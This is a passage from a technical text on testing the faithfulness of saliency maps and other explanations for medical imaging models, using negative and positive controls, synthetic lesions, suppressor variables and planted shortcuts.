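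## Randomised models, displaced regions and average anatomy as controls

A heatmap can mark the right part of an X-ray without containing any information about the patient or the model. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, measured how well eight saliency methods overlapped with the boxes radiologists had drawn around pneumonia. As a control, they averaged the boxes from other X-rays into one map and used it for every patient. This average map did better than seven of the eight methods.

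An overlap score therefore means little without a negative control, a comparison that should score badly. The random removal order and random internal directions in earlier sections are such controls. Testers can also randomise the model, move the radiologist's region, or swap the heatmap for another, and each control rules out a different explanation for a good score.

### Random weights, layer by layer

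An edge detector is a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that its output looks much like some saliency maps, although it involves no model at all. They designed a test to find out whether a saliency method depends on the model:

1. Compute the heatmap for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
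3. Randomise the next layer as well, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original, for example by rank correlation.

They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained, to see which layers a heatmap depends on. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that stays the same throughout the randomisation can't explain what the trained network learned.

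The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the model's weights were randomised, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation, which works back from the score to the pixels and discards negative values on the way, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

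In the experiments on Integrated Gradients and a simpler related method, gradient × input, the rank correlation fell to zero almost at once when the researchers kept the signs of the heatmap values, but stayed high when they dropped them. A small example shows why. For a model that adds up weighted pixels, gradient × input gives pixel $i$ the importance $w_i x_i$, its weight times its brightness. Take four pixels with brightness (0, 0, 0.9, 0.8). Trained weights of (2, 1, 3, −1) give a heatmap of (0, 0, 2.7, −0.8), and random weights of (−1, 2, −2, 1) give (0, 0, −1.8, 0.8). The signs have reversed, but the black pixels are still at zero and the bright ones still stand out, so the outline of the object survives in the many heatmaps that show only the size of each value.

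The choice of similarity measure also affects the result. Measured by structural similarity, which compares local brightness and contrast, Grad-CAM's heatmaps stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did.

### Shuffled labels

In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels among the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right. It could do this only by memorising the labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They write that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have been about the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

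Training a network on shuffled labels can expose a flawed explanation method that a test with random weights would miss. Such a network's weights still have structure, so a heatmap might differ between trained and untrained networks without reflecting what the network learned from the labels. In the experiments, gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence, even though the network had learned nothing useful about digits. This control requires an extra training run, while random weights need none. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) applied both kinds of randomisation to a pneumonia classifier.

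### Passing with a useless heatmap

A heatmap that ignores the model's weights can't be faithful to what the model learned, so a faithful heatmap must pass the randomisation test. But passing doesn't show that a heatmap is faithful. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and printed the resulting noise would easily pass, because it would produce a completely different picture after every randomisation.

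*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the randomisation check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. Passing it supports only the claim that the heatmaps depend on the model's weights, but researchers sometimes conclude more. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, found that its heatmaps changed a great deal when the weights were randomised, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Developers can also design a method to pass the check, as *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) did by modifying gradient × input so that the outlines disappear.

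Arun and colleagues brought the weight test to radiology, using two collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia. A method passed if the heatmap from the fully randomised network resembled the original less than the heatmaps of two different films resembled each other, averaged over 50 random pairs. XRAI, which builds its heatmap from whole regions, overlapped best with the disease in both collections but failed the weight test in both. Grad-CAM passed in both, but its overlap with the disease didn't beat that of the average region in either.

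On the pneumonia films, SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients passed the weight test, yet their heatmaps overlapped with the pneumonia better when the network was random than when it was trained. The heatmaps may still have been faithful, because a trained network may use evidence outside the box around the pneumonia. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which implies a pneumothorax but lies mostly outside the outlined region. Grad-CAM provides more direct evidence that passing the weight test doesn't guarantee faithfulness. It passes the test but did no better than a random order on the industrial-inspection network.

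The pass rule is a likely reason that guided backpropagation passed here after failing in 2018. Chest X-rays look alike, so the heatmaps of different patients may look alike too. If they do, a randomised heatmap needs to change less to fall below the threshold.

Failure on a single image isn't conclusive either. If a trained and a random network both respond mainly to the one bright object in a picture, their heatmaps will be similar even if both are accurate. The test needs many images, including some with several objects the network could have used.

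### Boxes in the wrong place

A heatmap that highlights half the film will cover much of any box, wherever the box is placed. To detect this, the tester scores the heatmap against the radiologist's box and then against boxes in other places. Broad heatmaps are common enough to make this check necessary. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that even its improved method sometimes finds the right anatomical region without locating the lesion.

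*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, July 2026) makes the most thorough use of displaced boxes so far. It tested six vision-language models. Three were MedGemma 4B and two fine-tuned versions of it, one adjusted in five layers around feature 3818 and one in all 34 layers. The others were LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, and CheXagent, a chest X-ray specialist.

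For MedGemma, they took the attention from the last piece of text to each of 256 image patches, averaged it over layers 10 to 20, and kept the top tenth. They compared the result with radiologists' boxes on 637 films from PadChest, a Spanish collection. These are the scores for the base model:

| Box | Coverage by attention |
|---|---|
| Radiologist's box | 0.037 |
| Same box, shifted | 0.042 |
| Box of random size | 0.048 |
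| Random box far away | 0.052 |

The true box got the least attention of the four, but its confidence interval, 0.031 to 0.044, includes the score for the shifted box. The attention is therefore no better at finding the disease than chance, as estimated from the misplaced box, and there isn't good evidence that it avoids the disease. The pattern was the same for the fine-tuned versions and for nine different groups of layers, so an unlucky choice of layers doesn't explain it.

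### Heatmaps that ought to pass

When every heatmap fails, the test may be at fault because the outlines are inaccurate or the measure is too insensitive. A positive control checks for this by including a heatmap that should pass a working test. Sadanandan and Behzadan used Grad-CAM on two classifiers trained on chest X-rays, a DenseNet121 and a ResNet50. The test set was 643 cases from CheXlocalize, in which radiologists had outlined ten kinds of finding pixel by pixel. Heatmaps from both classifiers clearly beat a shuffled control on every measure, so the outlines and measures can detect a heatmap in the right place.

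The contrast with the vision-language models is smaller than the researchers suggest. They stress that no heatmap from those models put more than 22% of its importance inside the outline, but one of the two classifiers put only 20.9% there. That classifier's brightest point fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, 12.5 percentage points above the shuffled control. For one version of MedGemma, heatmaps combining attention with gradients reached 39.7%, 17.1 points above their control. By this measure, the best MedGemma heatmaps did about as well as the positive control. But attention rollout put its brightest point inside the outline in only 0.3% of cases, and Qwen3-VL's attention never did.

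### Attention against the effect of hiding a patch

Overlap with a radiologist's outline measures plausibility. To test faithfulness, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran occlusion on the PadChest films. They divided each film into a 16×16 grid, covered the 256 patches one at a time with grey, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell, which gave a map of causal importance. They computed the rank correlation between this map and the attention map, which is 1 if the two maps rank the patches identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

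| Model | Correlation | Share of the effect inside the box | Share of attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, base | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL (8×8 grid) | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

A correlation of −0.098 is close to zero, with a slight tendency for patches that get more attention to affect the answer less. The sign was positive on 300 questions about films from VinDr-CXR, another collection with radiologists' boxes, where the three MedGemma versions had correlations of 0.05 to 0.06. In both collections, attention was a poor guide to what affected the answer. Other methods did no better on PadChest. For the base model, the correlation with the size of each patch's effect in either direction was −0.276 for Integrated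 Gradients and 0.010 for RISE.

The last two columns show that the two models' attention maps err in opposite directions. For MedGemma, the disease region affected the answer more than the attention map suggests. For Qwen3-VL, a fifth of the attention fell inside the radiologist's box but only 3% of the effect did, so the heatmap would reassure a doctor more than it should.

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation in the table, but this is not evidence that its heatmaps are faithful, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the effects. If hiding three patches lowers the model's preference by 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, a heatmap that ranks them in that order gets a perfect score, though none of the patches matters. Sadanandan and Behzadan had found earlier that LLaVA-RAD gives the same answer without the film 99.1% of the time, so there was almost nothing for a heatmap to explain.

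A tester should therefore first check whether the answer depends on the image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this by swapping the film for one from a patient with the opposite label, which should flip the answer, and by altering the original film slightly, which should leave the answer unchanged. Two of the models it tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B, missed the pneumothorax in all 432 films that had one, but still gave fluent anatomical reasons for their answers.

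Accuracy doesn't show whether a model used the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only version of MedGemma answered 83.8% of 80 questions about chest X-rays correctly, while three radiologists who saw the films scored between 58.8% and 81.3%. The study also compared hiding the relevant region with hiding an irrelevant corner. Hiding the relevant region changed 43% of the correct answers from a MedGemma model given the films. It changed 23% and 34% of the correct answers from two of the radiologists, and none of the third's 47. The third radiologist was surely looking at the films, so an answer that stays the same when one region is hidden doesn't prove that the reader ignored the image.

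The same caution applies to the 16×16 grid. Hiding one small patch of a large opacity leaves the rest visible, so the model's answer may not change. A finding smaller than a patch is merged with its surroundings. The researchers used a coarser grid for Qwen3-VL to save memory, which makes its figures hard to compare with the others. They also tried fills other than grey, and none produced a positive correlation for attention.

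The size of an effect depends on the fill, as their test of CheXagent shows. CheXagent doesn't expose the attention they needed, so they hid the radiologist's whole box and compared the effect with that of hiding a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the radiologist's box lowered the model's preference by 0.568 more than hiding the random region did with a grey fill, and by 0.692 more with a blur. On PadChest the difference was 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero. CheXagent's answers therefore depended detectably on the marked region only on VinDr-CXR.

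The patch-by-patch comparison omits the two classifiers, which matters more than the grid or the fill. Without a result for a heatmap that ought to pass, nobody can tell how high a faithful heatmap would score. The researchers did include the DenseNet in an insertion test, where its area was 0.690 against 0.666 for a random order. That difference of 0.024 is statistically clear but tiny, and the differences for the vision-language models reached the same size. The evidence that attention is a poor explanation of MedGemma is fairly good, since results from several methods and two collections agree, but the evidence that the classifiers' heatmaps are more faithful is much weaker.

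### Another patient's heatmap

A displaced box may land on a shoulder or outside the body. A heatmap that always marks the middle of the chest will beat it without using anything about the patient. A stricter control keeps the radiologist's box where it is and replaces the heatmap with one from another patient. In an invented example, a model reports an enlarged heart, and the tester measures how much of each heatmap falls inside a box:

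| Heatmap | Box | Share inside |
|---|---|---|
| This patient's | This patient's heart | 0.40 |
| This patient's | Same size, shifted | 0.12 |
| Another patient's | This patient's heart | 0.38 |
| Average heart region | This patient's heart | 0.42 |

The heatmap does much better than the shifted box but only slightly better than another patient's heatmap, so most of the 0.40 comes from the heart being in the same place in everyone. The other patient should have the same diagnosis and the same view of the chest, or the comparison will also reflect differences between diseases and views. A heatmap with shuffled pixels is a much easier control to beat, because shuffling destroys the normal anatomy along with everything else.

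### Where the disease usually lies

The last row of that table is a template, an average of the regions that radiologists marked in other patients. Another patient's heatmap shows what a method tends to highlight regardless of the film, while a template shows how far someone could get by knowing only where the disease usually is. Arun and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate prediction and computed the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

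| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Template | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The template's score is much higher for pneumonia, partly because the boxes are large and cover much of the lungs. A score of 0.40 would therefore be a good result for pneumothorax and a bad one for pneumonia. The networks in the bottom row are a positive control, because they show that the films contain enough information to do much better than the template. Arun and colleagues recommend such networks when a hospital wants to know where the disease is. These networks don't explain the classifier, though, because they are separate models.

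A template of average anatomy is hardest to beat for findings whose position varies little between patients. *Beyond Diagnosis* asked general-purpose models to give the coordinates of findings on a chest X-ray. GPT-4 did well on findings with a fixed position but struggled with those whose position varies. An average over all findings can hide this difference, so the tester should report results for typical and unusual positions separately.

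Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared models' attention with simple anatomical templates in an audit accepted at MICCAI 2026, a conference on medical image computing. According to The New Indian Express, the team, led by Parameswari Krishnamurthy, tested MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5 on thousands of public chest X-rays. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped best with the radiologists' regions, followed by MedGemma's. But the Russian news article *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026) reports that on typical cases the models' attention was no more accurate than the templates. Only the atypical cases showed that MAIRA-2 and MedGemma were locating the finding on the film itself.

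The tie on typical cases is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. When a lesion is in the usual place, a model that finds it and a model that always marks the usual place produce much the same heatmap. Those heatmaps differ when the case is atypical, and the two better models did respond to the film in those cases.

In the audit, localisation also got worse when the researchers removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the audit's principal investigator, suggested that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If so, the heatmap would partly result from the diagnosis, and it would mislead a doctor who took it for the cause. In a reader study of 124 cases, two radiologists rated MedGemma's heatmaps above MAIRA-2's although MedGemma's overlap was poorer, perhaps because a broader heatmap also covers the tissue around a lesion, which a doctor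 wants to check.

Neither the overlap nor the radiologists' ratings can show whether the highlighted place affected the diagnosis. A tester could check this with atypical films, where the lesion is far from its usual location. The tester would hide the lesion in one copy and the usual location in another, using masks of the same size and fill, and compare how far the model's score falls.

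## Synthetic data in which the right explanation is known

When a heatmap misses a radiologist's box, a tester can't tell whether the heatmap is wrong or the model used evidence outside the box. Synthetic data are meant to avoid this problem. Researchers decide what makes a case positive, so they know which features or pixels determine the label and can score an explanation against them.

### From formulas to real scans

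The most artificial data are tables of numbers generated by a formula. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) made datasets of 5,000 cases with 20 features each. In the simplest dataset, each case had a score for each of three classes, calculated as a weighted sum of the first five features. The label was the class with the highest score after a little random noise was added. A feature's correct importance is its weight times its distance from the average, as a share of the total. For example, if only two features contribute, one with a weight of 2 that lies 1.5 above average and one with a weight of 1 that lies 1 above average, their contributions are 3 and 1, so their correct importances are 75% and 25%. The last 15 features have no effect on the label, so any importance an explanation gives them counts as an error.

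Simple pictures are closer to medical images. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that scores explanation methods on several synthetic datasets. In its easiest pictures, a T-shaped Tetris piece near the top left indicates one class, and an L-shaped piece near the bottom right indicates the other. The correct explanation covers both places in every picture, because a missing T is as informative as an L.

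Simulated patients and scanners are more realistic. For example, a program builds a virtual breast, places a lesion in it, and computes the mammogram a scanner would produce. Researchers know exactly where the lesion is. They can also image the same breast without it, and change the radiation dose without harming anyone.

The least artificial of these datasets consist of real scans with synthetic lesions added. The anatomy varies as it does in real people, but the researchers no longer control everything in the image.

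### Round and irregular lesions

The best-known dataset of this kind comes from Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*. They took brain MRI scans of 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37 and added lesions modelled on white matter hyperintensities, small areas of damage that become common with age. They made each image as follows:

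1. Fill a square with random noise, blur it, and turn every pixel black or white, which leaves a scatter of blobs.
2. Compute each blob's compactness, $4\pi A/p^2$, where $A$ is its area and $p$ its perimeter.
3. Keep blobs above 0.8 as "regular" and blobs below 0.4 as "irregular".
4. Place three to five blobs of one type at random positions in a slice of brain, without overlap, and blend them with the tissue.
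5. Save the same blobs on a black background as the correct explanation.

A circle has a compactness of 1, and a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide has a compactness of 0.26. The network has to classify each slice by the type of lesion it contains. This distinction has no medical meaning, but Oliveira and colleagues chose it because a choice between "healthy" and "lesioned" would leave the healthy slices without a correct explanation.

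If the lesions in a slice cover $n$ pixels, the score is the share of the heatmap's $n$ highest-valued pixels that lie inside a lesion. For example, if the lesions cover 400 pixels and 260 of the heatmap's top 400 lie inside a lesion, the score is 0.65. Two edge detectors and a network with random weights serve as negative controls.

The researchers took VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, pretrained on either everyday photographs or MRI slices labelled by sex, and retrained different numbers of its layers on the lesions. All but the least retrained versions were more than 90% accurate. Yet on the 2,371 test slices that every version classified correctly, the heatmaps from each explanation method ranged from very good to very poor. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the heatmap for any one patient. Networks pretrained on photographs were more accurate,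 but among networks of similar accuracy, those pretrained on MRI had better heatmaps.

Many heatmaps missed some of the lesions, but this isn't necessarily a fault, because all the lesions in a slice are of the same type and a network can classify the slice from just one. Suppose a slice has four lesions of 100 pixels each and the network uses only one of them. A perfectly faithful heatmap would mark only those 100 pixels, so its score could be as low as 0.25.

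*EXACT* includes a measure that avoids this problem, the share of the heatmap's total importance that falls inside the lesions. The same heatmap gets a perfect 1.0. But this measure can't detect the opposite error, in which the network used all four lesions and the heatmap shows only one. A third measure, earth mover's distance, is based on how far the importance would have to move to cover the lesions evenly, so it penalizes a near miss less than a distant one.

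### A feature that only removes noise

The lesion mask has a deeper problem, which is easier to see with two numbers than an image. Suppose a laboratory machine drifts from day to day. Its reading for a patient is $x_1 = s + d$, where $s$ is the signal from the disease and $d$ is that day's drift. A sample with no blood in it gives $x_2 = d$. The best linear model is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly.

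| Patient | Disease | Signal $s$ | Drift $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | No | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | Yes | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | Yes | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The blank reading $x_2$ averages 2 in both the healthy and the sick patients, so on its own it carries no information about the disease. But $x_1$ alone isn't enough to distinguish patient B from patient C. With a decision threshold of 1, the model $x_1 - x_2$ classifies all four patients correctly. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress noise in another variable.

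An ablation test shows that the model depends on $x_2$. If the tester replaces patient B's blank reading of 3 with a reading of 1 from another day, the score rises from 0 to 2 and the model reports a disease that B doesn't have.

An explanation could therefore correctly name $x_1$ alone, as the only feature related to the disease, or both $x_1$ and $x_2$, as the features the model uses. The same can happen in the brain scans. The lesions blend with the tissue beneath them, so a network may use the surrounding tissue to work out what the lesion adds. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but their benchmark counts any highlighted pixel outside a lesion as an error. It therefore tests whether a heatmap shows what is related to the disease, and can penalize a heatmap that faithfully shows what the network uses.

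### Which answer an explanation should give

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, argue that explanations should leave out suppressors. In their example, a model detects epilepsy from seizure activity in one part of the brain and uses a probe in an unaffected part as a suppressor, to cancel noise. A heatmap that marks both parts may lead a doctor to suspect the healthy one.

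For linear models, there is a known correction. It replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output $\hat{y}$, which measures how far the two rise and fall together:

$$a_j=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,\hat y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)}.$$

For the four patients, the outputs are 0, 0, 2 and 2. They have a variance of 1, a covariance of 1 with $x_1$ and a covariance of 0 with $x_2$, so the weights (1, −1) become (1, 0) and the explanation no longer includes the blank sample. PatternLocal, a method by Gjølbye and colleagues, extends this to neural networks. It fits a simple linear model around one case, as LIME does, and applies the correction using similar cases from the training data. The neighbourhood has to be fairly wide because, among cases almost identical to the patient's, $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary nearly independently and the correction returns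 roughly the original weights.

Developers looking for shortcuts have another reason to want suppressors left out of heatmaps. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that a misleading cue can make a model fail in a new hospital, whereas a suppressor often makes it more accurate. A developer who sees both in a heatmap and removes both may make the model worse.

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) argue instead that an explanation should describe how the model produced its output, even if the model relies on something undesirable. The laboratory example supports their view. A contaminated blank sample will make the diagnosis wrong, and an explanation that shows only $x_1$ gives the doctor no reason to check the blank.

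Calling $x_2$ irrelevant is also misleading. Patients B and C both have $x_1 = 3$, and only $x_2$ shows which of them is sick. Because $x_1$ has two causes, the disease and the drift, once its value is fixed, learning about one cause tells us about the other. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats suppressors as a case of this effect, called collider bias. It notes that judging features one at a time keeps irrelevant ones out of an explanation but misses information that exists only in combinations. For example, if a disease is present when exactly one of two markers is high, each marker alone may carry no information about the disease, and a one-at-a-time measure would give both of them zero.

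A test of faithfulness has to count $x_2$ as correct, just as it would count albumin in a model that uses it to correct a patient's total calcium. A doctor could misread $x_2$, but a label such as "used to correct $x_1$" would address that risk without hiding anything. The covariance is more useful to someone searching for new signs of a disease. Anyone who publishes a benchmark should state which of the two answers it scores as correct, since a method can do well on one by failing on the other.

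### Confirming that the model used the lesion

A model may ignore a lesion that a researcher has planted in an image. A heatmap that marks the lesion is then wrong about what the model used, but the benchmark still scores it as correct.

High accuracy only partly shows that a network relies on the right features. In the brain scans, only the shape of the lesions determines the label, so a network that is right 90% of the time on new slices must be using the lesions in most of them, but not necessarily in all. A network that recognises the lesions in 80% of slices and guesses on the rest will be right 90% of the time, and one in nine of its correct answers will be luck.

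Katakam scores only correctly classified cases, since a network that gets a case wrong may have used other features. This is sensible, but a network may also use other features in cases it gets right. On the two harder datasets, the network got every training case right even though random noise determined some of the labels. It must have memorised those cases, possibly using the irrelevant features.

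Katakam's own explanation method filters out patterns that have little effect across the training data as a whole. Of the methods compared, it gave the irrelevant features the least importance on all three datasets. On one dataset, it gave them 24% of the importance, compared with 41% from SHAP. If the network does use irrelevant features for some patients, the filter hides this and the method's benchmark score improves.

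Changing the lesion and measuring the effect is safer. Synthetic data make this unusually easy because the tester still has the slice without the lesion, so there is no gap to fill with a black square or a generator. The tester can also swap round lesions for irregular ones in the same positions. If the network's output doesn't change, the slice can't be used to test a heatmap. Removing lesions one at a time and then in groups shows which ones the output depended on.

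Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use measurements of this kind as the correct answer. One of their datasets contains silhouettes of invented birds with six parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. They remove one part and take the fall in the model's score as that part's true importance. The design comes from an earlier dataset, FunnyBirds, whose training images include birds with missing parts, so that a bird without wings resembles images the model was trained on. Because the importance is measured from the model's own behaviour, the test works even for a model that is often wrong.

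They compared nine explanation methods on silhouettes, time series and tables, though not every method on every type of data. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the six methods they tried on silhouettes all scored between 0.29 and 0.38. RISE scored highest on time series, at 0.52. On tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98, and the next best method scored 0.78.

The 0.98 mostly reflects how the researchers measured importance. For tables, they lowered one value by a hundredth of its range and recorded the change in the output, which is almost the definition of a gradient. The test therefore favours the gradient, as expected from Yeh and colleagues' proof about infidelity. Methods such as Integrated Gradients compared each case with a row of zeros, so they measured something different. Removing one part at a time also misses redundant evidence, as it did with the hospital's token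 and lettering.

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, confirmed the source of the signal without adding an artificial one. They used unaltered brain scans of about 45,000 people and trained networks to predict a measurement of one region, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. A network could estimate the raw volume from other parts of the brain, because head size and ageing affect all of them. The researchers therefore estimated this shared variation from measurements of other regions and subtracted it, leaving only what was particular to the caudate.

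Masking the region reduced the share of the variation that a network could predict to almost zero. This is good evidence that the signal was in that region, especially if a network trained on masked scans also fails. Otherwise, the drop could be partly because the network wasn't trained on scans with a hole in them.

### Four criteria from scientists at the FDA

In June 2025, four scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, proposed a way to evaluate the explanations that come with medical AI. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, set out four criteria, to be tested in this order:

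1. Consistency: similar images should get similar explanations.
2. Plausibility: the explanation should agree with what experts mark.
3. Fidelity, their word for faithfulness.
4. Usefulness: the explanation should help clinicians do the task better or faster.

This order saves money because the first three steps need only existing data and the last needs a study with clinicians. The results go on a scorecard, along with the method's intended use and known failures.

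They demonstrated the first three criteria on 150 simulated mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. The model was a lesion detector trained on simulated fatty breasts with lesions of 7 mm radius. They tested it on 5 mm lesions so that it would make some mistakes. They compared two kinds of heatmap. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and records how the output changes. Eigen CAM shows the dominant pattern of activity in the network, whether or not that pattern affects the output.

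The heatmaps from both Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM changed noticeably when the researchers altered the radiation dose or rotated the image, although the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM agreed better with the position of the lesion. It also did better on fidelity, which the researchers tested by randomising the network's weights and by masking the region each heatmap marked most strongly. Masking Ablation CAM's region lowered the detector's accuracy, while masking Eigen CAM's region had little effect. This favours Ablation CAM, but the researchers did not mask a random region of the same size as a control.

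Part of their reasoning about fidelity is doubtful. In one example, they masked the strongest region and the prediction didn't change, but the heatmap changed a great deal. They take this to indicate higher fidelity. But the unchanged prediction suggests that the model may not have needed the region, and so the original heatmap may have been wrong. A large change in the heatmap shows only that it responds to the image.

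The evaluation could also discard a heatmap that correctly marks a hospital's token, because a method must pass on plausibility before anyone tests its fidelity. The researchers recommend judging the two criteria independently, but that is hard to do when a method must pass each test to reach the next.

The journal version, *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), sets no pass mark for any criterion, leaving developers to justify a threshold for each use. It didn't test usefulness. It acknowledges that the loss of model accuracy after randomising or masking has several possible causes, so a drop doesn't prove that the model's reasoning changed. A disclaimer states that the article does not represent FDA policy.

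### Does a ranking carry over to patients?

A hospital that chooses an explanation method because it ranked first on a synthetic benchmark assumes that the method will also do best on its own patients. The evidence for this is poor, since rankings often change even between synthetic datasets.

PatternLocal is a clear example. It clearly beat the other methods on most of the harder Tetris pictures. Gjølbye and colleagues then tested it on 2,500 images from the artificial-lesion benchmark, shrunk to 128 × 128 pixels. These are some of the results (lower is better throughout):

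| Method | Distance from lesions, whole heatmap | Distance, values above 0.9 only | Share of importance outside lesions, values above 0.9 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

On whole heatmaps, PatternLocal did worse than an edge detector that uses no model. It had the shortest distance only when the researchers kept just the highest values, and even then 83% of its importance lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients. They argue reasonably that readers look mainly at the strongest regions, but the table doesn't support their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods. They also tuned its settings using the known lesion positions, which aren't available for real patients.

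Siegel and colleagues found that the ranking of explanation methods reversed between everyday photographs and brain scans. On the scans, SmoothGrad reliably located the correct regions, while Grad-CAM often missed them. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the pixels, also marked regions unrelated to the task. On the photographs, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation did well and SmoothGrad did worse.

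The researchers blame methods designed for photographs, which contain sharp-edged objects. That is plausible, but the right answer is also less certain in tests on photographs. Scoring a heatmap by how well it covers the object in a photograph means assuming that the network ignored the background, whereas the masking experiment had checked where the signal was in the brain scans.

The same study comes closest to testing the lesion benchmark on real disease. It trained a network to predict the total amount of white matter hyperintensities and compared its heatmaps with outlines of each person's real lesions. SmoothGrad again did best. This evidence is weaker than the results for single regions, because people with many lesions tend to be older and have other signs of brain ageing that a network could use.

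Artificial lesions may also be too easy to find. Clark and colleagues report that five heatmap methods gave a translucent watermark about twice the average importance, whether or not the watermark had predicted the label during training. A method that favours bright pixels will do well on bright lesions without reflecting what the network learned. In Oliveira and colleagues' images, the lesions are brighter than the tissue around them, although real white matter hyperintensities usually look dark or are hard to see on that type of MRI. The backgrounds are also young, healthy brains without the shrinkage that often accompanies real lesions.

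A tester can check for this bias by inverting the pixel values, so that bright pixels have low values, and retraining the network. Inversion preserves the information in the picture, but in Clark and colleagues' experiment some methods then gave less importance to the watermark than to the same area without it.

Results on ordinary hospital data don't show whether an explanation is right, because the right explanation isn't known. Katakam's method had the lowest score for irrelevant features on all three synthetic datasets, but it came last of five in a ROAR test on real census data. That test neither confirms nor refutes the synthetic ranking, because the five areas under the curve ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401 and ROAR tests an average ranking of features, not the explanation for one person.

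A hospital can narrow the gap by testing explanations on its own model. It could insert realistic simulated nodules of different sizes and brightness into its own normal scans and keep the scans in which the model's score clearly rises. A heatmap for one of these scans should mark the nodule, because nothing else changed. A method that misses many of the nodules is unsuitable for that model, at least for nodules. A method that marks them all, including the faint ones, has passed a test on the hospital's own model and real anatomy, although a real cancer may also change the surrounding tissue in ways the simulation leaves out.

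## Planted shortcuts as a test of explanations

Inserting a nodule tests whether a heatmap marks evidence that a model should use. Auditors worry more about shortcuts, which are evidence the model shouldn't use, such as a hospital's token. Researchers therefore also plant shortcuts to build a model with a known fault, then check whether its explanations reveal the fault.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran an influential experiment of this kind in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

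### Building the faulty model

The experiment has five steps:

1. Choose one class and add a mark to its training images. For example, paste a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a child before puberty.
2. Train a network on the altered images, and train a clean network for comparison.
3. Take test images that the network assigned to other classes, add the mark, and count how many switch to the marked class.
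4. Call the network faulty if more than 85% switch, and clean if fewer than 10% switch for every mark and every class.
5. Compute explanations from both networks, for images with and without the mark, and compare them.

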